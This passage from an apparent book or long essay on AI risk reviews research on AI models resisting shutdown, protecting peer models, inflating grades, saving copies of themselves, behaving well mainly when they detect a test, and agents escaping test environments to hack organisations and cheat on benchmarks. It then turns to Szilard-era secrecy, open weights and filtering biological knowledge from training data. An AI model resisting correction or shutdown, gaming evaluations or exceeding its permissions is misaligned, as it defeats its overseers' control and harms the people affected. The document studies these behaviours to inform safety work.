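Finding no resistance in 1,000 runs doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. A model that resisted 0.3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of never resisting in 1,000 runs (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). DeepMind's researchers accept that resistance could return in a modified test. They also didn't test Grok 4, the model that had responded least to Palisade's instructions.

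The last two rows of the table are the most useful for judging motive. A model with a strong desire to survive should have resisted more when it learned that a newer model would replace it, and it should have kept resisting after it handed in its answers. Instead, resistance stopped when the work was finished, as expected on the instrumental account.

A commenter on DeepMind's post argued that the researchers had misdescribed their result. In the commenter's view, the models had worked out that shutdown would prevent them from finishing the task, which is the reasoning people fear, and had merely given more weight to a clear order. One of the researchers replied that avoiding shutdown to finish a particular task is different from a general tendency to seek survival, and that the test gives no evidence of such a tendency.

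Both are right about what happened, but the commenter's point matters more for the future. If only a clear order stops an AI from acting on this reasoning, safety depends on people foreseeing every situation that needs such an order.

### A lesson from a chimpanzee

In the 1970s the psychologist Herb Terrace tried to teach sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim. The project seemed to be going well until he studied the recordings and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people do not want, risks the same mistake.

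Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, object that many claims about scheming rest on anecdotes and that studies often lack control conditions. They add that the field has no agreed theory of what would count as evidence, and that researchers describe models as "willing" or "pretending" when a simpler explanation would do.

They illustrate the point with a model that wavers between two desserts after researchers tell it to recommend dessert A but also inform it that dessert B is better. A model that must both solve every problem and shut itself down faces the same kind of conflict, yet nobody would treat wavering over desserts as a threat to humanity. DeepMind's result supports this view of the Palisade test. On the blackmail scenario, Summerfield and colleagues point out that Anthropic admits in its supplementary material that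 it put the model under strong pressure and ruled out other ways to reach the goal.

Their criticism is most convincing as a warning against drawing conclusions about motive or about how common the behaviour is outside the laboratory. It is less convincing as evidence that the behaviour is harmless. Companies that deploy agents will sometimes give them conflicting instructions by accident, and an agent that ignores a shutdown command because its instructions conflict still keeps running. DeepMind's researchers likewise treat their finding as evidence of a risk of accidents.

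### Newer models and ordinary requests to stop

Later studies have used more models and better controls. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted requests to stop into recordings of ordinary programming work, which look less like a trap than an office full of incriminating emails does. The agents could also check whether a request came from their operator, which matters because an agent should ignore a stranger who tells it to stop.

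Seven models went through 63,000 trials in all. They failed to comply in 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of cases across the three collections of recordings. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2, a collection of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The last column covers 32 stop requests that Biyani and colleagues planted in data the agent read while working, which the agent should have ignored.

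| Model | Failed to stop, could check the request | Failed to stop, could not check | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

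Fable 5, an Anthropic model, shows why a single rate can mislead. It ignored nearly a quarter of the genuine requests to stop that it could not check, but also all but one of the planted ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually stopped for anyone, which would make it easy for an outsider to disrupt.

On these tasks, the reason agents gave most often for failing to stop was doubt about the request. It accounted for 39% of the failures, though most of those came from Qwen. In another 22%, the agent put the task first. In a second collection, which used real developers' conversations, 61% of the failures came after the agent had confirmed that the request was genuine. Kimi K3, for example, confirmed a request and still postponed the shutdown because its finished work was "unsubmitted". These failures look much more like attempts to finish a task than like self-preservation, although the reasons a model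 gives may not be what drives its behavior.

In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues found far more self-preservation. They tested 15 models in 142 scenarios in which a simulated person left the agent to make a decision about itself, such as whether to report its own mistake or hand its work to a replacement. Agents acted to preserve themselves in 26.4% of episodes. The rate ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had nearly always stopped when Biyani and colleagues told it to.

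The two studies measure different things. Biyani and colleagues' agents received a direct order in the middle of a job, while Zhang and colleagues' agents had a choice, often with a strong reason to choose badly. Zhang and colleagues also count open argument and delay as self-preservation, but in 70% of the episodes with self-preservation, the person did not get the outcome they needed. In 43%, the agent appeared to comply in conversation but never took the step it had promised or claimed to have taken.

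Zhang and colleagues also varied eight features of the scenarios one at a time. When the agent faced restriction instead of deletion, self-preservation blocked the desired outcome in 12% of episodes, down from 24%. This was the only change that reduced how often agents cited their own fate, while four others reduced how often they cited the task. So agents can respond to threats to themselves as well as to their work, at least when nobody has given them a clear order. DeepMind's researchers found no such effect when they threatened to replace Gemini, but they had first told it exactly what to do.

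### Models that protect other models

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter and colleagues, 2026) reports that eight models protected another model without being told to. Models that resist shutdown only to finish their own tasks should have no reason to do this. In some scenarios, an agent had to grade a second agent's work, and an honest grade would have led to the second agent's shutdown. Some models inflated the grade. Others interfered with the shutdown itself or, in scenarios about managing files, moved the other model's weights to a different server.

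*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a peer with which it had a friendly history in 99.7% of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused the task and argued that its peer deserved an appeal.

Knowing of a peer also made models more protective of themselves. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown 1% of the time when alone and 31% when it knew of a peer. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* reports larger increases, from 1% to 43% for GPT-4o and from 2% to 83% for Gemini 3 Flash.

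Pressure to finish a task does not easily explain these results. Kahn reports that in March 2026 Google DeepMind researchers traced earlier findings of blackmail and sabotage largely to prompts that stressed how important the goal was. Without such language, the behaviour almost disappeared. Dawn Song, who led the research on peers, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such language. But they did include a history of trust between the two agents, which may have acted as a cue, as in the case of Nim.

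*Peer preservation in LLMs* describes an attempt to repeat the experiment with five of the models. Most results were in the same direction as the original ones, but their size was less reliable. The results for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original figures by more than 20 percentage points, and Potter and colleagues also got different results when they reran that model. Within one family of models, small versions generally protected their peers more than large ones did, so the behaviour doesn't simply increase with ability.

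The replication also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The four models tested did not protect people significantly more or less than they protected machines. This makes it less likely that the models were showing "something resembling AI solidarity", a possibility Potter and colleagues had raised (Fortune, 2026). The models may have learned from human writing to stand by a colleague, or they may have applied a lesson about avoiding harm too broadly, extending it to the shutdown of software.

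In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) report a more controlled case in which models protected a way of behaving. They asked AI judges to label whether another model had followed its instructions. That model had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When the prompt explained that developers would use this label to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74% of the time. When the prompt reversed the consequence, the rate on the same transcripts fell to 3%.

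Only the stated consequence changed, so it must have influenced the label. This resembles Omohundro's prediction that systems will protect their goals, and Bostrom's suggestion that software may prioritize its goals over its own survival. But a stricter definition of "non-compliant" largely solved the problem for Opus 4.8, which then gave the correct label 92% of the time. Lynch and colleagues had also chosen refusals that Claude models tend to approve of, so the results can't be used to rank Claude fairly against other companies' models.

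Lynch and colleagues found a clearer case of self-preservation in a simulation where an operator retired a Gemini agent that had instructions to accept shutdown gracefully. The agent wrote "I can't risk being deleted", saved copies of its memory, and secretly kept one after the operator objected. Because the researchers were searching for striking examples like this one, it doesn't show how often agents do this.

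### Do models replay human stories?

Anthropic's researchers now think the original blackmail came largely from what the model had learned in pretraining. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) note in *Teaching Claude Why* that almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations without software tools, so acting as an agent with access to a company's email was unfamiliar to the model. They think it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in such a story would, a pattern it had probably learned from science fiction.

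They tested this idea in two ways. In one scenario, they gave the AI a name other than Claude, and it misbehaved more often, as if the new name had separated it from the character that its safety training had shaped. They also trained a model on fictional stories about AIs behaving well. Misbehaviour in the tests fell significantly, even though the stories were not about blackmail or similar traps.

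The second result shows that stories can change the behaviour, but it doesn't prove that other stories caused it. That explanation fits the peer experiments, since characters who protect their friends are as common in fiction as computers that fight to survive. It also fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that deletion provokes more resistance than restriction, because deletion is more dramatic in a story.

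The Next Web (2026) points out that an AI playing the part of a blackmailer does the same damage as any other blackmailer. The explanation that models learn this from stories still matters because it suggests that developers can reduce the behaviour by changing the text they train models on.

### Training the behaviour away

Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI in a similar dilemma behaved well. This reduced its average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15% across three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. When the examples also discussed the values behind the decision, the rate fell to about 3%.

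Another method worked as well with far less text, using examples in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. The AI itself was never under threat in these examples. In a separate experiment, stories about good AIs and documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave, together cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. According to The Next Web, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the original evaluation.

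A score of zero on that evaluation can be misleading, because a model can learn to pass the test without learning to behave better elsewhere. Training on dilemmas similar to the test lowered the score but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained this way and had a blackmail rate close to zero. But in situations very different from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained this way.

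Lynch and colleagues report that when researchers at Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns Sonnet 4.5 uses to represent that it is being tested, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. The earlier comparison for Claude Opus 4 did not show whether recognising a test changes behaviour or merely accompanies it. This experiment altered the recognition directly, so it is much better evidence that Sonnet 4.5 behaves well partly because it detects a test.

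Training can also make models self-preserving. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models that learned from single answers to treat their continued operation as worth preserving, then argued for it in longer conversations about shutdown and replacement. The effect was strongest when the answers explained what the model itself stood to lose. Kutasov and colleagues found that reasons help good behaviour spread to new situations, and it seems they can help self-preservation spread too.

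### Agents that left their tests

All the resistance described so far happened in experiments, mostly with fictional companies and simulated switches. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed cases in which agents had left test environments and entered real organisations' systems.

OpenAI's case included the breach of Hugging Face. According to The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026), the company said that models taking a cybersecurity test had begun working together on ways to cheat. They set up a secret message board to exchange ideas, and staff did not notice for weeks. Kervin (2026), in *The AI did exactly what it was told, and that's the problem*, also says the models broke in to cheat on a benchmark, and that nobody had told them not to.

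A week after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reported that its models had escaped a test and hacked three organisations (ABC News, *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations*, 2026). *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) counts five known cases at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between July and August.

A year after Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute called for better evidence, the institute published a study of its own. Cross reports that agents in the study took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, about 8%. The agents used models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Stokel-Walker in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. OpenAI disclosed two more escapes on the day the institute published its findings. The cases that emerged that day included an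 agent that faked identities to plant malware and another that broke into a real website (Constantin (2026), *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*).

According to OpenAI, its agents were trying to get a high score, which means they were pursuing an assigned task by forbidden means rather than trying to preserve themselves. *Peer preservation in LLMs* points out that the agents helped one another, but helping another agent cheat is different from saving it from shutdown. The motive in Anthropic's cases is less clear, because breaking into an organisation's systems could serve many goals. An assigned task is the more likely explanation because the break-ins happened during testing, but that doesn't establish it.

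The incidents still support part of the instrumental argument. Agents that break into a company to improve a test score behave much like Omohundro's chess robot, which takes other people's resources. If they can treat access to someone else's computers as a useful step, they could treat staying switched on the same way, but they would have a reason to do so only if they expected a shutdown.

### Behaviour, motive and ability

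Summerfield and colleagues distinguish a system's propensity to do something from its capability to do it. A model might know how to prevent its shutdown but never try, or it might try without the skill to succeed. Its motive is a separate question, because a model might resist shutdown because it is trying to finish a task, imitating a story or misunderstanding an instruction.

Several groups have observed self-preserving behaviour in models from many companies, and it persists at low rates even when the order is clear and the agent has confirmed it. Unfinished work and confusing instructions explain much of it, but they don't explain why models protect their peers or why the threat of deletion affects their behaviour in Zhang and colleagues' scenarios. No experiment has shown that a model values its survival for its own sake. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic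 General-Purpose AI* adds that the studies it reviewed looked only at reactions to an immediate threat, so they would have missed an agent that hid its abilities or prepared long in advance.

The best evidence of AI systems' ability to preserve themselves comes from agents that apparently had other aims. To cheat, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and went unnoticed for weeks, both of which a self-preserving agent would need to do. They did not escape human control, since the company eventually found out and could still act.

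Most of the shutdown tests asked the agent to stop itself. If operators send such a request to a million agents and 0.1% ignore it, about 1,000 agents keep working, whatever their reasons. This is a nuisance, but the operators lose control only if the agents can also prevent them from cutting the power from outside, or have already copied themselves somewhere the operators can't reach.

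## Withholding knowledge from people and from AI models

If a dictator could do great harm with some piece of knowledge, an obvious remedy is to keep it from him. In 1939, a group of physicists tried to keep knowledge about the energy in uranium from Hitler. AI developers can try something similar by withholding a model from the public or withholding dangerous facts from the model.

### Szilard's appeal for silence

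Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If a neutron hits an atom and two neutrons come out, those two can hit two more atoms, and the number keeps doubling. Szilard feared from the start that this could lead to a bomb. In 1935, as the historian Spencer Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret*, he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists were unenthusiastic. They thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the version he had in mind at the time. They also considered secrecy foreign to science, and because he had patented the chain reaction, they suspected him of wanting money.

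At the end of 1938, scientists in Germany discovered fission, the splitting of uranium atoms by neutrons. Szilard soon discussed the news with physicists at Columbia University in New York. If fission released more neutrons, a chain reaction might be possible after all. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist there, to keep the work secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and preparing for it.

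In February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose team in Paris was working on the same question. He warned that such bombs would be especially dangerous in the hands of certain governments, and said he would send a cable if the Americans agreed on secrecy. When weeks passed without a cable, the French assumed he had dropped the idea, and in March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

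That same month German troops occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia. Fermi still disliked secrecy, but he accepted the majority's wishes and asked the journal *Physical Review* to hold back Columbia's papers. Szilard and his friends then worked out a scheme that would have required fairly little sacrifice from scientists, who would send their papers to journals as usual to establish who had made each discovery first. The journals would delay printing, and laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. Two prominent British physicists promised support, as did a rival group in Washington. Niels Bohr also went along, although he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

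Only the French had not yet agreed. Joliot-Curie's team called the proposal "very reasonable" but too late, and a second cable gave his final opinion as "to publish now". On 22 April the team reported that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, so the report made a chain reaction look easier than it was. The report convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Three German scientists wrote to their government about it, and Weart concludes that the publication set off official research in Germany and Britain.

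### When any one of many can publish

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg (2016) call this problem the unilateralist's curse. It arises when each member of a group can take an action that affects everybody. Even if all of them mean well, they will judge the consequences differently, and the action goes ahead if just one of them, the most optimistic, thinks it worthwhile.

Suppose five laboratories have the same result, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each laboratory has an 80% chance of recognising this. If only one of them could publish, the chance of a mistake would be 20%. If any of the five can publish, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. This is the same formula as for many holders of a destructive power, except that p is now the probability of an honest mistake instead of malice.

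If the laboratories followed a majority vote, the chance of publication would fall to about 6%. Requiring all five to agree would cut it to 0.03%, but would also make it harder to publish something beneficial. If each laboratory has an 80% chance of recognising the benefit, the chance that all five agree is only 33%, so at least one laboratory is likely to block a useful result. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position give weight to the rest of the group's views, even when they could act alone. Fermi did this when he accepted the majority's wishes.

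Joliot-Curie's decision fits the model only partly. He was no more optimistic than Fermi or Bohr, who also thought a bomb unlikely in the near future. But he believed strongly in open international science, and he expected that somebody else would publish if he did not, in which case his team could lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. As far as he knew, the pact was the idea of two refugees on the fringes of Columbia's physics department. An American news service had also wrongly reported that the Washington group had published the same discovery. Weart thinks the French might have found the scheme more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them about it.

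So to avoid the curse, a group's members need both good judgement and the knowledge that the others will hold back, because anyone who stays silent alone bears the whole loss. Szilard came to see this, and later suggested paying young physicists extra for results they did not publish.

Physicists in America solved the problem in 1940 by taking the decision away from individual authors. In June two researchers at Berkeley published the first step towards making plutonium, a new element that turned out to be suitable for bombs. They hadn't noticed any connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had already begun asking journal editors to send every paper on fission to a committee before printing it, and within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on the subject. The government took no part.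 By then the German army had defeated France, and people who would have refused a few months earlier were willing to cooperate.

### What secrecy delayed

Some of the withheld papers look important. In May 1940 Louis Turner at Princeton wrote one predicting that a reactor could produce the element later named plutonium, and Szilard persuaded him to hold it back. *New report* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) summary of its study of Szilard, rates the efforts to withhold papers as more successful than his secret patent. It is harder to show that these efforts changed what Germany did.

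The best-known example concerns graphite, a form of carbon. The reactors physicists were planning needed a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In spring 1940 Fermi and a colleague found that carbon absorbs very few, so graphite might work. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the measurement. Fermi lost his temper, but a senior colleague sided with Szilard and the measurement stayed secret. In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe tested graphite and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. Germany relied on heavy water instead and never obtained enough. Weart suggests that if the Americans had published their measurement, the war might conceivably have gone differently.

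Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, give good reasons to doubt this. Bothe's graphite was the purest that German industry made in quantity, but it contained more boron, a strong neutron absorber, than any graphite the Americans considered. Another German physicist detected the boron within months. A German army review in February 1942 mentioned the impurities and still ruled carbon out, because purifying it further was practically impossible. The purest graphite comes from petroleum coke, but Germany's imports from America had stopped in January 1940, and steelworks badly needed the coke that was left. The Americans succeeded largely because they found an exceptionally pure coke in Pennsylvania and gave graphite the highest wartime priority.

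The Germans would have learned from the American figure that pure carbon works. But they could hardly have used that knowledge without pure carbon, so keeping the figure secret probably protected much less than Weart supposed.

How little uranium a bomb needs may have been a more important secret. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need kilograms of the right kind of uranium, not tons. The historian David Holloway says in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* that the Germans never reached this conclusion. When their captured scientists heard about Hiroshima, even Werner Heisenberg was unclear about how much material a bomb required. But two Soviet physicists arrived at a figure of 10 kilograms by themselves, using a method from a paper that Peierls had published openly after wondering whether he should.

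### What secrecy failed to prevent

Szilard's scheme was aimed at Germany, but Stalin got the bomb. Soviet scientists had a strong tradition in physics and could read the early papers. Maslov's *About Necessity to Organize Activities in the Use of Atomic Energy*, a secret letter to the Soviet defence minister in February 1941, cited recent research, mostly published abroad, as evidence that a chain reaction was possible.

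Breit's committee had hidden the details of fission research, but Georgy Flyorov, a physicist serving as a lieutenant in the Soviet air force, noticed that American, British and German scientists had suddenly stopped publishing on the subject. He concluded that they were working on it in secret, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge him to build a uranium bomb without delay.

Stalin's government already had much better information than this. In October 1941 a Soviet spy in London had passed on a British report concluding that a bomb was feasible within a few years. According to Holloway, Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap, and the government took no action. The German army was also approaching Moscow, so a weapon that might be ready in three years was not a priority. Stalin ordered a small research project only in September 1942, and it is unclear how much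 Flyorov's letter had to do with it. When Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, finally saw the British report that autumn, he wrote that a bomb was much more feasible than he and his colleagues had thought.

The most valuable intelligence came from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bomb. He described the plutonium bomb in detail, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, followed the same design. Holloway thinks Soviet physicists could have succeeded without spies, though more slowly.

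The Soviet bomb project grew from small to enormous because of a fact that was public. The destruction of Hiroshima proved to everyone that the bomb worked, and two weeks later Stalin made building one the state's highest priority. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the programme in some way, about half of them searching for uranium or mining it. In August 1945 the Soviet Union had not known where its uranium would come from, and the general in charge of the American project believed that the United States controlled about 90% of the world's supply of uranium and thorium. In 1946 Soviet prospectors found large deposits in East Germany.

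Secrecy therefore caused some delay, but so did the shortage of materials. Soviet scientists found 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany, which Kurchatov estimated saved them about a year on their first reactor. Neither obstacle could stop a government that knew a bomb was possible and was willing to spend whatever it cost. The delay may still have mattered a great deal. A German bomb in 1949, for example, would have come four years after Hitler's defeat.

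### Should anyone be able to download a powerful model?

Bohr came to favour telling Stalin about the American project before the bomb was used, because he hoped the common threat would bring the two sides together. Holloway no longer shares this hope, but he still thinks it would have been better to tell Stalin that the project existed, without revealing how the bomb worked. AI developers can make the same distinction by publishing what a model can do, so that others can prepare, while keeping its weights private.

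Publishing the weights goes much further. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it. Users can also cheaply remove its safeguards by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little more on examples of their choice. Even users with good intentions can weaken the safeguards by accident. A company can ban a user who plans an attack only if the model runs on the company's own servers. Legal conditions do not help much. Meta's licence forbade military use of its open models, but people allegedly used them for the Chinese military.

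The unilateralist's curse applies almost exactly to the release of AI models. A company may decide a model is too dangerous to release, but Özcan and colleagues note that another company can publish a similar one after minimal testing. Commercial rivals also have a reason to publish first, as rivals did in 1939.

The main argument for open weights is that they prevent a monopoly. If only a few companies and governments have powerful AI, their leaders have the exclusive access that makes an AI-enabled coup easier. Open-weight models let a newspaper, a court or a small country run a capable system that no foreign company can switch off. Independent researchers can also examine these models for faults the developer missed or concealed. Özcan and colleagues also expect economic benefits, though they admit there is little direct evidence about advanced models.

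Both sides have a point because they are worried about different people. Secrecy protects against the many people who could carry out smaller attacks, but it favours the few insiders who could become rulers. Suppose 100 insiders control a powerful model, and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of trying to seize power with it. The chance that at least one tries is about 10%. Publishing the weights might help everyone else resist. But if publication gives a million people the means to carry out a smaller attack, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, the chance of at least one attack is about 63%.

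The numbers are invented, and the choice depends just as much on how bad a "smaller" attack would be. Most people would probably accept more fraud by lone users to avoid a dictatorship, but not a higher risk that a lone user starts a pandemic. The case for openness is therefore strongest for abilities that defenders can use as well as attackers, such as finding software flaws so that people can repair them, although each flaw is dangerous until it is repaired. The case is weakest where one successful attack causes damage that nobody can undo. Özcan and colleagues make a similar recommendation, that developers release a model's weights only if they have credible evidence that they can limit the risks.

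Open weights also give citizens only limited protection against rulers. A citizen who downloads a model still needs expensive chips to run thousands of copies of it, and a government has far more chips. A dictator who could never have built the model can download it too. This is a strong reason to prefer the shared access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose, which doesn't require making the weights public.

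As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese and are some months behind the strongest public models from American companies. According to Özcan and colleagues, the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the gap was between 5 and 22 months, depending on the task. With a gap of this size, secrecy at the leading companies mostly delays the spread of capabilities. People everywhere will probably soon be able to download models that match these companies' current public models, whatever the companies decide. But the gap is also large enough to give insiders an advantage, particularly as the leading companies have stronger models that they have not released, so the world faces some danger both from insiders and from wide access.

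### Removing knowledge from the model

A developer who wants to publish a model's weights might first try to make sure the model doesn't know anything very dangerous. One way is unlearning, which means training a finished model to lose particular knowledge. This usually hides the knowledge instead of removing it, so a small amount of fine-tuning brings it back. The alternative is to filter dangerous material out of the data before training.

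In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering knowledge related to biological weapons out of training data. Their test questions covered subjects close to the dangerous ones, so that the test itself would not spread anything harmful. The filter worked in two stages. A program searched each document for words from a list, and if it found at least two, it sent the document to a small language model that judged whether the content was a concern. A stricter version skipped the second stage and removed every document the word search had caught, about 8% of the main training text. The two-stage filter used less than 1% as much computing power as the training.

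They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general knowledge and common sense, but much worse on the biology questions. In one version of the biology test, they did no better than chance. Always picking the longest answer gave a score of 46% on the original multiple-choice questions, compared with 25% for random guessing among four options. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that models could answer without knowing any biology.

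To test how easily the missing knowledge could be restored, the researchers fine-tuned the models on the missing subject, as an attacker would. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within several hundred training steps, but the filtered models were still substantially resistant after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes. Even harmless fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal activity when a dangerous subject comes up, but it did not restore any of the biology that the filter had kept out.

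The 10,000 steps of the attack took only about 17 hours on two specialised processors. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the harder part for an attacker would be collecting good text to train on. The collection they used, together with its test questions, cost over $200,000 to make, even though the material was fairly harmless. An amateur would struggle to pay for something like that but a government could easily do so, which means filtering protects much better against a lone attacker than against a dictator.

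Filtering gave no protection when O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, because the models could still understand the passage and use it well. A model that can search the internet can therefore look up much of the knowledge that filtering removed. Circuit breaking did stop models from using such passages, so it is a useful addition to filtering. But none of the defences the researchers tested worked against fine-tuning combined with a helpful passage.

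This weakness matters less if the person asking could find and understand the same passage without the model. A company that keeps its model's weights private could even use the weakness to its advantage, by training the model without dangerous biology and then letting it consult a library on the subject only when the user is a trusted vaccine researcher.

The researchers also trained models on false biology. This did not convincingly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that text which merely sounded like biology helped the models guess.

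### Filtering more precisely

Removing whole documents discards harmless text, because a long article on farm animals may contain only one worrying paragraph. In January 2026, Rathi and Radford tested the filtering of individual tokens in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using ordinary medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They reported that filtering tokens reduced medical ability as much as filtering documents did, with less damage to other abilities, and that the effect grew with the size of the model. For the largest models they trained, a developer would need roughly 7,000 times as much computing power to reach the same level of medical ability as without filtering.

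Rathi and Radford also found that developers could still train the filtered models to behave properly on medical topics. This partly addresses the worry that a model has to understand a danger to handle it safely.

Every filter depends on labels that identify dangerous text, and good labels are hard to get for billions of documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) mentions a filter that caught 98% of the text it targeted, but only 44% of what it removed was really a concern, and some of the rest was probably useful. The paper favours knowledge localisation, which steers dangerous knowledge into a chosen set of weights during training so that developers can delete those weights afterwards. Knowledge from unlabelled dangerous text tends to end up in the same weights. In one earlier experiment, the approach still worked when the labels covered only half of the harmful examples, which would be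 far too few for a filter.

None of this shows what would happen with the most capable models. O'Brien and colleagues' models were small and could do little more than answer short questions. A system that can solve open problems in mathematics might work out some missing facts from the related science it did learn, as the Soviet physicists did with Peierls's published method. Rathi and Radford's finding that filtering works better in larger models is encouraging, but it concerns what a model learns during training, not how much a far stronger model could deduce when an expert asks it to.

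### Are facts the bottleneck?

All of these methods assume that only a lack of facts prevents a person from making a dangerous weapon. The fission case gives some reason to doubt this, since the Soviet Union had the British report for about a year before acting on it and then needed hundreds of thousands of workers. A biological weapon requires far less equipment than a bomb programme, but it still requires people with laboratory skills.

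Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI makes up for a lack of experience. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly split them into two groups. One group could use only the internet. The other could also use the leading language models of the time, with some of the companies' safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, everyone worked without human guidance on a set of laboratory tasks that together stood in for producing a virus. The judges didn't know who had used AI.

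Four of the 77 people with AI completed the central tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. People with AI tended to get further through the individual steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

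So few participants completed the central tasks that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of doing so. Experts and skilled forecasters had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish. The trial is therefore stronger evidence against a dramatic effect from the models of 2025 than against a moderate one. Hong and colleagues also spared participants from obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do.

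In February 2026, the same month as this trial, Zhang's *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reported a very different result for work done entirely on a computer. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. They also did better than experts using the internet on three of the four tests with expert scores. The models working alone often did better than novices using them.

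The most likely explanation for the contrast is hands-on skill, often called tacit knowledge because it is hard to put into words. A person can read how to ride a bicycle and still fall off. In the laboratory trial, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, probably because a video shows how somebody moves and what a healthy sample looks like. If this explanation is right, removing facts from a model does less to prevent an attack than people might expect, because an amateur with all the facts would usually still fail.

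But lack of practice was probably not the only problem. The models sometimes made mistakes that beginners could not recognise, and Zhang found that beginners often failed to get the best results from the models. Better models and more experienced users would reduce both problems. One task that experts had expected to depend heavily on hands-on skill was also much easier for beginners than the experts had predicted, with or without AI.

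These trials are weak evidence about the models of late 2026, which are far more capable. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, partly because new tools could automate some of the laboratory work that now takes practice. The need for practice has never limited a dictator in the same way, since he can hire people who learned these skills at university.

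### Harms that need no special facts

The need for hands-on skill offers no protection when the harm takes place inside computers. An AI agent that can write a program to break into a network can also run it, leaving no step for an unskilled person to get wrong. A filter can't easily help either, because a model needs largely the same knowledge to attack software as to write and repair it.

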